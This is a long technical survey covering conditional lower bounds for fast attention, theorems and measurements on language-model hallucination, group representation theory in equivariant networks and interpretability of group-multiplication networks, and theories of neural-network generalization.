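An attention layer that compares every token with every other computes a million scores for 1,000 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, Josh Alman and Zhao Song (2023) asked whether any algorithm can closely approximate the layer's output much faster. Their answer depends on how large the entries in the query and key vectors are. They assumed that the number of entries in each vector is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens, and they required a very small error. If the entries stay well below √log n, an algorithm can run in time close to n by replacing the exponential with a low-degree polynomial, which lets it sum over the keys once instead of separately for every query. If the entries reach a constant multiple of √log n, no algorithm can run in time n^(2−ε) for any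 ε > 0, provided the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true-or-false setting of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most k variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. According to SETH, for each ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n). Alman and Song's lower bound is conditional on SETH because a fast algorithm for attention would yield an algorithm for k-SAT faster than SETH allows.

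The connection is the orthogonal vectors problem, the problem of deciding whether two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones contain an orthogonal pair, meaning one vector from each list that never have a 1 in the same place. In 2005 Ryan Williams showed how to turn k-SAT into this problem. His method splits the n variables into two halves and writes a vector for each of the 2^(n/2) settings of each half, with a 1 for every condition that the half-setting fails to satisfy. Two half-settings together satisfy the whole formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. For example, in the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)", the vectors for x are (0,1) if x is true and (1,0) if it is false, and those for y are (0,0) and (1,1). The vector (0,0) is orthogonal to both vectors for x, so the formula is true whenever y is. Since N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps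 would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k.

Attention can find such a pair. Multiply each vector in the first list by −C, where C = 2 ln N, and use the results as queries. Use the vectors in the second list as keys with value 0, and add one more key, made entirely of zeros, with value 1. A query then scores 0 on the extra key and on every vector orthogonal to it, and −C or less on all the others. Its output is

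1 ÷ (1 + Σ e^score),

where the sum runs over the second list. If the query has an orthogonal partner, the sum is at least 1 and the output is at most ½. If not, the sum is at most N·e^(−C) = 1/N, so for N = 1,000 the output is above 0.999. Anyone who could compute attention to within 0.1 in N^1.9 steps could therefore solve orthogonal vectors about as fast. With Alman and Song's scaling, this simple version needs numbers that grow like log N. They get down to √log N by going through an approximate nearest-neighbour problem, and in 2019 Chen and Williams proved a close relative of that problem equivalent in difficulty to orthogonal vectors.

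In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which for every fixed k has an exponent of at most a constant times

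n log log n ÷ √log n.

For large enough n, this is below any fixed fraction of n.

This removes the k-SAT argument for the hardness of orthogonal vectors, but the reduction from orthogonal vectors to attention is a separate proof and still holds. As Fortnow points out, a hypothesis can be false without its consequences being false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains that the reductions go only one way, so nobody knows how to turn the new k-SAT algorithms into a faster one for orthogonal vectors. The conjecture that orthogonal vectors needs nearly N² time remains open, even for vectors of length proportional to log N. Alman and Song's bound can therefore be restated to say that attention with large entries needs nearly quadratic time if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true.

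Other hypotheses give this conjecture only partial support. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many bounds that relied on a weaker relative of SETH by basing them on a hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis excludes only algorithms that take time 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the length of the formula. It is too weak to support the attention bound in the same way, because it permits k-SAT algorithms far faster than 2^(0.95n). Brunner and colleagues also note that a version of SETH for conditions of unlimited length is still open. Williams's split works for conditions of any length, so this version still implies a nearly quadratic bound for orthogonal vectors, and hence for attention, if the vectors may be much longer than log N. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another hypothesis that had supported bounds for such longer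 vectors. It concerned the search for fully connected groups in networks whose links join three or more points.

Chukhin also proves, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits of AND and OR gates with any fixed depth need at least N^(2−ε) gates to solve orthogonal vectors when the vectors are somewhat longer than log N. But these circuits must be enormous to compute even a majority vote, so the result does not extend to algorithms that add and average numbers, as attention does.

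It is now harder to know how far to trust the orthogonal vectors conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why theorists believed three popular hypotheses. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which SETH implies. The other two were that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes nearly n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes nearly n³. The reasons in the notes for believing all three were little more than personal opinion and many people's failure to find faster algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, then lowered the exponents for the last two problems to 1.9992 and 2.9995. SETH and the hypotheses about these two problems were all false, although some theorists had based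 results on the conjecture that at least one of them was true, since it seemed unlikely that separate research communities had all missed something.

The evidence for the orthogonal vectors conjecture is of the same kind, so it ought to count for less than it did before October 2026. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) defended assumptions such as SETH, despite some doubt that they were true, partly because nobody was likely to disprove them soon. That was a prediction about research as well as a claim about mathematics, and AI has since changed the research. Fischer recommends treating such hypotheses as markers of the limits of known algorithms, which is a sensible way to read the attention bound too.

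Neither the new algorithms nor the lower bounds have changed much for engineers. In *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026), Vitalik Buterin calls most of the autumn's new algorithms "galactic", because their constant factors are too large for them to matter at any practical size. Even without those factors, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n² when n is a million. OpenAI's exponent for k-SAT, computed with base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, is 1.05n for a thousand variables and 0.97n for a million. Alman and Song's lower bound has just as little practical relevance, because it concerns the worst possible input and a tiny error. Their fast algorithm is more informative, because it helps explain why attention is easier to speed up when the numbers are small.

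### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every computable model must do so on some question. They use a diagonal argument. Given any list of models h₁, h₂, h₃, … that a program can generate, and a list s₁, s₂, s₃, … of all possible questions, they define the correct answer to sᵢ as one that none of the first i models gives. A program can compute this answer by running those i models. Model h₅ is then wrong on s₅ and every later question, and every other model on the list is likewise wrong infinitely often.

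The theorem is correct, but it concerns correct answers defined to contradict the models, whereas a politician's birthplace does not depend on what any model answers. The theorem shows that for every list of models there exists some set of correct answers that every model on the list fails to match. This is compatible with a model that makes no mistakes about the actual world, and a lookup table can answer any finite set of questions perfectly. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination among phenomena that do not appear in smaller models, but the theorem can neither support nor explain that, because it applies to models of any size, even one with ten parameters.

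Xu and colleagues also count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". This choice matters even where the truth is independent of the models. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But a model that answers only when it has a proof, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never makes a false claim about whether a program stops.

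Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat abstention as a way to avoid hallucinating. Their statistical argument applies to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Such a model can also be used to classify statements, by accepting those it gives a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when there are many more possible errors than valid answers. The second is small when the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

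Training data doesn't distinguish an obscure person's true birthday from the other 364 dates unless it states the birthday. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a standard estimate of the share that has not appeared at all. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Unlike the diagonal argument, this gives a number that a measurement could contradict. But the theorem doesn't apply to models that abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database of known answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. The bound also may not hold for a deployed chatbot, because training after the base stage can destroy calibration.

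"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to how developers score models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. OpenAI's summary of the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy was similar, but when they did not give the right answer, o4-mini gave a wrong one 99% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33% of the time.

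Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, calls this last figure the hallucination rate and measures it on its own test, AA-Omniscience. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Xu and colleagues' theorem applies equally to all four models, because all are computable, and it would still hold if their rates were 1% or 99%. The theorem justifies rejecting any claim that a model answers every conceivable question correctly, but it gives no reason to tolerate a rate of 59% when another model's rate is 4%.

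The rate covers only the questions whose answers a model does not know. If two models each know the answers to 60% of the questions, a rate of 4% means false answers to 1.6% of all questions, and a rate of 59% means almost 24%. A model that always abstained would score 0%, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues' account suggests that the fifteenfold gap comes largely from how developers reward guessing. Testing that would require models that differ only in their scoring rule, but these four differ in many other ways.

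## Group representation theory in network design and interpretability

Group theory is the mathematics of symmetry, and representation theory is the part that represents symmetries as matrices. Engineers use representation theory to build networks that are guaranteed to respect a given symmetry, such as the rotation of a molecule. Researchers also use it to describe what some trained networks have learned.

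### Groups, representations and equivariance

A group is a set of operations where any two combine into an operation in the set, one operation does nothing, and every operation has an inverse. Bracketing doesn't affect the result of combining them, though the order of the operations may. The rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. For example, a turn of 270 degrees followed by one of 180 equals a turn of 90.

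A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to every element g of the group, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). If the corners of the square are labeled with the numbers a, b, c and d, a quarter turn changes the list (a, b, c, d) into (d, a, b, c), and a 4-by-4 matrix of zeros and ones makes the same change.

That representation has three separate parts. The sum a + b + c + d stays the same under a quarter turn. The combination a − b + c − d changes sign. The pair (a − c, b − d) becomes (d − b, a − c), which is a quarter turn of a point in the plane. The three parts don't mix, and none splits further over the real numbers. Each is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. As *MatrixNet* (2025) explains, every representation of a finite group splits into irreps by Maschke's theorem.

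A function f is equivariant under a group if transforming its input by any element g of the group transforms its output to match, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). It is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. A network that marks the water in a satellite photograph should be equivariant under quarter turns, while one that only reports whether the photograph contains a lake should be invariant.

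### The convolution theorem and its assumptions

A layer that takes four numbers on the corners of a square and returns four new ones has 16 weights in general. If the layer is equivariant, the weight from the first corner to the second must equal the weight from the second to the third, and so on around the square. That leaves four free weights, one for each distance around the square. The layer applies the same four at every corner, so it is a convolution. Counting by irreps also gives four, because the layer can multiply the sum by one number and the alternating combination by another, and it can rotate and stretch the pair, which takes two more.

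Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved this in general. A feed-forward network is equivariant under a compact group if and only if each of its layers computes a generalized convolution,

(f ∗ χ)(u) = Σ_v f(uv⁻¹) χ(v),

where f is the layer's input, χ is a learned filter, and v runs over the group. Ordinary convolution has u − v in place of uv⁻¹. A compact group is, roughly, one of finite total size, such as the rotations of a sphere.

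The "if" half gives engineers a guarantee. The "only if" half applies only to networks in which every layer transforms along with the input, because that is how Kondor and Trivedi define equivariance. The theorem does not rule out that a network could learn to give the same output for rotated inputs through layers without this structure.

The best-known application is the convolutional network (CNN), which slides the same small filters across an image. If the image shifts, the output should shift with it. But translations of the plane do not form a compact group, since a shift can be arbitrarily large. Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis still covers this case with small modifications. They also extend each image to an infinite grid, with zeros outside the picture.

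Real CNNs depart from this object in three ways. First, when a camera moves, part of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters, and filters near the border work on made-up padding values. Second, the scene is continuous, so an object can move by half a pixel, which is not a shift of the grid. Third, and usually most damaging, most CNNs save computation by repeatedly shrinking the image, keeping only every second position, and a one-pixel shift does not correspond to any shift of the coarser grid.

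*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, which keeps the larger number in each neighbouring pair. The signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). If the signal is shifted by one place to (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), the output is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the pattern is lost.

### Shifting a photograph by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often such a shift changes a network's answer. They gave CNNs 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, each in two versions shifted by one pixel. When the photographs were cropped as in training, the answers of three common architectures changed for between 5% and 14% of them. A second test shrank each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed it on a black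 background, and one network's answer changed 29% of the time. The figure of "up to 30%" therefore comes mainly from images unlike the training data, but even the lower figures are well above the zero that the theorem would suggest.

All these networks had trained on randomly shifted crops. Azulay and Weiss found that this training made the networks' predictions stable under shifts mainly for images that resembled the training set. Shifting the image almost never changed the prediction for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with ordinary cropping.

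They also restored the missing assumption by training a small CNN without any shrinking steps on 32-by-32-pixel images. Its outputs were perfectly stable, including for images rescaled to sizes absent from its training data. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a version with shrinking steps. This is good evidence that the theorem's guarantee carries over when its assumptions hold, but such a network requires too much computation to run on large photographs.

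Zhang's repair, which needs less computation, follows the signal-processing rule of blurring before discarding samples. Zhang takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and only then keeps every second value. The two versions of the example signal now give (½, 1, ½, 1) and (¾, ¾, ¾, ¾), which differ by only ¼ at each place. On ImageNet, the strongest blur made a network called ResNet50 give the same answer for two shifts of a photograph 2.1 percentage points more often. Doubling the number of layers raised this rate by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

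The repair is only partial because blurring fully protects a linear system, and a network is not linear. Azulay and Weiss illustrate this with a single spike, which blurring turns into (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0). Keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) for one position of the spike and (1, 6, 1, 0) for the next. Both add up to 8, so a network that summed them would give the same result. But if the next layer ignores everything below 5, only the 6 in the second sequence remains. In their tests, networks with Zhang's blur still changed their answers for about 15% of the shrunken photographs.

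*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduces a pooling rule that achieves exact shift invariance without blurring. Its stability tests used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Circular shifts avoid border effects, but cameras don't produce images shifted this way.

### Equivariance learned from data

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them with attention, so their architecture does not enforce shift equivariance. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compared them with CNNs by measuring how fast a model's output changes as the image begins to shift or rotate. Across 410 trained image classifiers, the more accurate models tended to be more equivariant. Among models of equal accuracy, CNNs and transformers did not differ significantly in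 equivariance, and many transformers were more equivariant than many CNNs. Zhang's blur improved equivariance less than a larger model, more data or a better training procedure did.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns exact equivariance in every layer. If a network deviates from exact equivariance even slightly, the theorem can't be used to determine which architecture comes closer to it. Gruver and colleagues trace much of the remaining error to the nonlinear steps, which create finer detail than the pixel grid can hold. Both CNNs and transformers contain such steps.

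Learned equivariance also weakened on unfamiliar inputs. The equivariance error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about as large for CNNs as for transformers. A harder comparison used handwritten digits rotated to any angle, where invariance clearly matters. A transformer pretrained on other images misclassified 1.14% of the digits, compared with 2.28% for an early network with built-in rotation equivariance and 0.68% for a later one.

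### Molecules, proteins and scale

The theorem's assumptions hold much better for molecules than for photographs. A model of a molecule usually takes the coordinates of its atoms as input, and with no pixel grid or border, rotating them is exact apart from rounding. The physics is also exactly symmetric, since rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces on its atoms. Gruver and colleagues therefore expected built-in equivariance to stay valuable for molecules despite their results on images. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) lists applications in which it improved accuracy or reduced the data needed, including forces between atoms, quantum mechanics, particle physics and robotics.

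Even so, AlphaFold, a prominent system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, dropped the built-in equivariance of its 2021 version in AlphaFold 3, published in 2024. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit. They relied instead on data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. The convolution theorem guarantees that a network respects a symmetry, but it does not imply that building the symmetry in is the best way to get accurate predictions.

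Brehmer and colleagues tested the choice on a simulation of rigid objects that fall and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant under all rotations, reflections and translations of space. With little data, the equivariant model was much more accurate, but data augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary model was trained on the same examples thousands of times.

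More surprisingly, the equivariant model also won with practically unlimited data. At every computing budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, its error was about half that of the ordinary model. The fitted curves for the smallest achievable error at budget C were

ordinary: 1.03 ÷ C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14 ÷ C^0.236.

The first formula implies that the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But Brehmer and colleagues counted nominal operations, and report that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware inefficiently. That difference could cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage until someone writes faster code.

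The curves also do not establish what happens in much larger models. If extrapolated, they meet at about 10^27 operations, but the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the gap may equally well never close. Brehmer and colleagues studied one task and one pair of architectures, and they do not regard the question in their title as settled. Their result is compatible with AlphaFold 3, since the value of built-in symmetry may depend on the task, the amount of augmentation and the quality of the code.

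### Networks that learn to multiply

Representation theory is also used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm that a trained network carries out. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two elements of a group, a and b, and output their product ab. Their main example was S₅, the group of the 120 shuffles of five cups, where ab means "first b, then a". These networks first memorize the training pairs and only much later get the remaining pairs right, a delay called grokking.

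Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some irrep.
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab. For the rotations of a square, take a = 90° and b = 180°, and let ρ be the ordinary 2-by-2 rotation matrices. The product ab is a rotation by 270°, and the score of an answer c is 2cos(270° − c). The answers 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° score 0, −2, 0 and 2, so the correct answer, 270°, has the highest score.

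The evidence from a network trained on S₅ looked strong. The network's input weights could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17. One matched the sign representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the other 16 matched the standard representation, whose 4-by-4 matrices have 16 entries. Every active unit belonged to one of these two irreps. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrices of ab, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Deleting the parts that depended on a or b alone had no effect.

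Across 50 random starts, the networks differed in which irreps they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm was universal but its details were not.

### The same measurements, explained by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up but reached a different conclusion. Their explanation starts from subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 shuffles that leave the first cup in place form a subgroup. The shuffles that move the first cup to the second place form a coset of that subgroup, and there are five such cosets, one for each place the first cup can end up. In almost every unit, each input's contribution took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

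For the sign representation, the two explanations coincide. Let s(a) be 1 for an even shuffle and −1 for an odd one. Then

s(ab) = 1 − ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) − ReLU(s(b) − s(a)),

because both ReLU terms are zero if the signs agree, and one of them is 2 if they differ. This multiplies two 1-by-1 matrices. It also checks whether a and b lie in the same coset of the even shuffles. Nothing distinguishes the two descriptions except the choice of words.

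With the standard representation, the difference is real. In the following circuit, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which Stander and colleagues found in one unit. The circuit has one hidden unit for each pair of starting place i and final place k, 25 in all. Each unit takes the value of the place from which a moves a cup to k, subtracts the value of the place to which b moves the cup at i, and applies a ReLU. If the combined shuffle moves the cup from i to k, these two places are the same and the unit outputs 0.

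To score a possible answer c, the output layer adds up the five units that match where c moves the five cups, then negates the total. The correct answer scores 0. For a wrong answer, the five differences are not all zero, but they still add up to zero because the same five values appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At least one difference is therefore positive, which makes the score negative. The circuit thus always finds the correct answer without multiplying 4-by-4 matrices.

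It would still pass the tests that favoured matrix multiplication. The five values sum to zero, so the inputs to every unit lie entirely in the standard representation. The deletion experiment would also ruin this circuit. A unit's output, averaged over all pairs with the same product, is 0 if the product takes cup i to k and 2 otherwise. Apart from a constant, this average is a combination of entries of the standard matrix of ab, and the experiment deletes that part of the hidden layer.

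Some agreement with representation theory is also unavoidable. Any function on a finite group is a sum of entries of its irreps, much as any periodic sound is a sum of pure tones, so irreps would appear in any network trained on this task, even one that had only memorized the table. The finding that the network needed just 17 of 120 dimensions is informative, but it narrows down where the computation takes place more than how it works. The matrix explanation does not predict that the units took so few values, because a typical combination of entries of the standard matrices can take up to 120 different values, one for each shuffle.

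### Grading explanations by what they prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two accounts. The standard matrices act on four-dimensional space, where they permute five evenly spaced vectors, one for each cup. The networks' weights are built from these vectors, which is why Chughtai and colleagues saw irreps while Stander and colleagues saw a few values. The 25-unit circuit is a special case. Wu and colleagues also found that a network's score for c approximately depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. This is equivariance in both inputs, which the networks learned without it being built into the architecture.

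Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by using each to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without trying every input. Their method gives a valid bound even if the explanation is wrong. For S₅, their own explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and took a third of the time needed to check all 14,400 pairs. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

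This test is more demanding than measuring how much of the weights' variation an explanation covers, because a proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. It is not decisive, because a weak bound may mean that the explanation is incomplete or only that the proof is crude, and a more ingenious proof might derive stronger bounds from the older accounts. For more than half of the networks, even the unified account fell short of 95%. The proofs also ignore rounding errors.

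In a network with only 14,400 possible inputs, the choice of explanation matters little in practice, because anyone can test every input. But interpretability researchers hope to predict the behavior of much larger models on untested inputs, and the mechanism matters for those predictions. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in a setting this simple and well understood.

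Theorists have since tried to derive the learned structure from the training process. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, from almost every random start, each hidden unit settles on a single irrep. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and training on the whole multiplication table, so it cannot explain how networks correctly multiply pairs left out of training. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks with polynomial activation functions learn the irreps one at a time, in an order set by how the inputs encode the group.

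Both results help explain why Chughtai and colleagues could sort the units by irrep. That does not make either result evidence for matrix multiplication over cosets, because each unit in the 25-unit circuit also stays within a single irrep.

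## Theories of why networks generalize

The networks that learned to multiply shuffles also gave correct answers for pairs missing from their training data. Success on new examples is called generalization. To explain it, statisticians compare the training error, the share of training examples a model gets wrong, with the test error, the share it would get wrong among all new examples from the same source. A generalization bound is a proven limit on the gap between the two errors.

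### Uniform convergence

Suppose someone fixes a classifier and then draws m random examples. Its error on them is an ordinary sample average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it differs from the test error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is less than one in 10,000.

Training undermines this argument because it chooses the classifier after seeing the examples, and it may choose one that fits them by luck. The standard remedy is uniform convergence. This means that, with high probability, training and test error are close for every function in a class at once, including whichever one training picks. For a class of N functions, we can add up the individual chances of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is then at most

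√( ln(2N/δ) ÷ 2m ).

A network with 1,649,402 parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32 × 1,649,402) functions. With 50,000 training images, the standard generalization bound for a finite set of functions limits the gap between training error and expected error on new images to about 19. That gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous.

Many of those functions are nearly identical, so theorists looked for better measures of a class's size. One is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Each example gets a random label, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the agreement between those labels and the best-fitting function in the class, averaged over many random labelings. It is near 0 for a class that cannot fit noise and 1 for a class that can fit any labels.

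### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on real networks. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones and trained without changing any settings. A network with 1,649,402 parameters, as in the example above, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

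The same architecture and training method therefore produced a gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and training method has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be below 0.9. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple class would have failed to fit the random labels, so its training error would have been high.

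Regularization, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting, did not resolve the problem with the classical account. Without it, test accuracy on ImageNet with true labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With two common regularizers, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, a smaller network, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when a penalty on large weights was active.

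Lawrence Chan (2026), in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes these experiments as the end of a period of cautious optimism. When asked what results would have supported the older theory, Chan suggested that random labels might have needed a hundred times as many training steps, or been impossible to fit. In the experiments, they took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. A reader objected that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered bounds that assign different values to different functions in the same class. Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to those bounds, because a network trained on true labels may end up at a simpler function than one trained on random labels.

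### Bounds that grew with more data

Theorists pursued that idea, and by 2019 they had many bounds that depended on the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples by a wide margin. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of examples, while two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error to 37% of its former value and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8 or more.

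The bounds grew because the complexity measures in their numerators together grew faster than the √m in the denominator, where m is the number of training examples. One measure, the distance the weights had moved from their starting values, grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Another, the product across layers of the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input, grew roughly in proportion to m. Crude bounds based on counting parameters do shrink as m increases. The newer bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples, so they do not always grow with m.

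The assumptions were mostly sound. The bounds were true and applied to ordinary trained ReLU networks and random samples, but they gave no information about the test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no refinement of this kind can work. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The other part is a list of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m. The classifier outputs the sign of w₁·(signal) + w₂·(noise). Its weights start at zero, and one gradient step over the training set gives

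w₁ = 2mu, w₂ = y₁z₁ + … + yₘzₘ,

where zᵢ is the noise in the i-th training example.

On any input, the signal contributes 4m|u|² = 4 in favour of the correct label. The noise in a new input is unrelated to w₂, so its contribution averages 0, with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D = 1,024m, the standard deviation is 1, so the noise almost never outweighs the signal and the classifier generalizes very well. On the i-th training example, however, w₂ contains the same noise as the input, which adds about |zᵢ|² = 32 to the signal's 4. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

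The altered dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence lets us ignore some datasets, with a total probability of at most δ, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. If δ is ¼, the datasets we keep have a total probability of at least ¾, and so do their altered versions. These two collections overlap with probability at least ½, so we keep many datasets together with their altered versions. The bound must then cover a classifier trained on one of these datasets and tested on its altered version. The classifier's test error is close to 0 and its error on the altered version is 1, so the bound must be nearly 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that this training method produces, all of which generalize well.

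Nagarajan and Kolter extended the argument to a neural network with an experiment. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly like 1/√m, where m is the number of training points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally probable dataset. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, even with some 60,000 points. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point but ran between the spheres almost everywhere else.

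They conjecture that large networks generally learn boundaries like this, which are simple overall but complicated near the training data. The proof covers only their examples, and they acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

### Bounds that are not vacuous

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", concern a network with random weights. Someone chooses a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error of networks drawn from Q is at most their average training error plus

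√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) ÷ 2m ).

KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If many settings of the weights near the trained ones work equally well, Q can be broad, which keeps this term small.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a sharper version on a two-class form of MNIST. For a network with about 471,000 parameters, they proved a test error of at most 16.1%, while the measured error was 3.4%. With random labels their bound exceeded 100%, as it should, so it distinguishes the two cases that Zhang and colleagues had compared. But the bound applies to a randomized network, which they had trained further to make the bound small, not to the original network. Similarly, in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting w₂ to zero gives a classifier with a good bound, but that bound does not carry over to the classifier that training produced. Nagarajan and Kolter also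 show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous in their examples.

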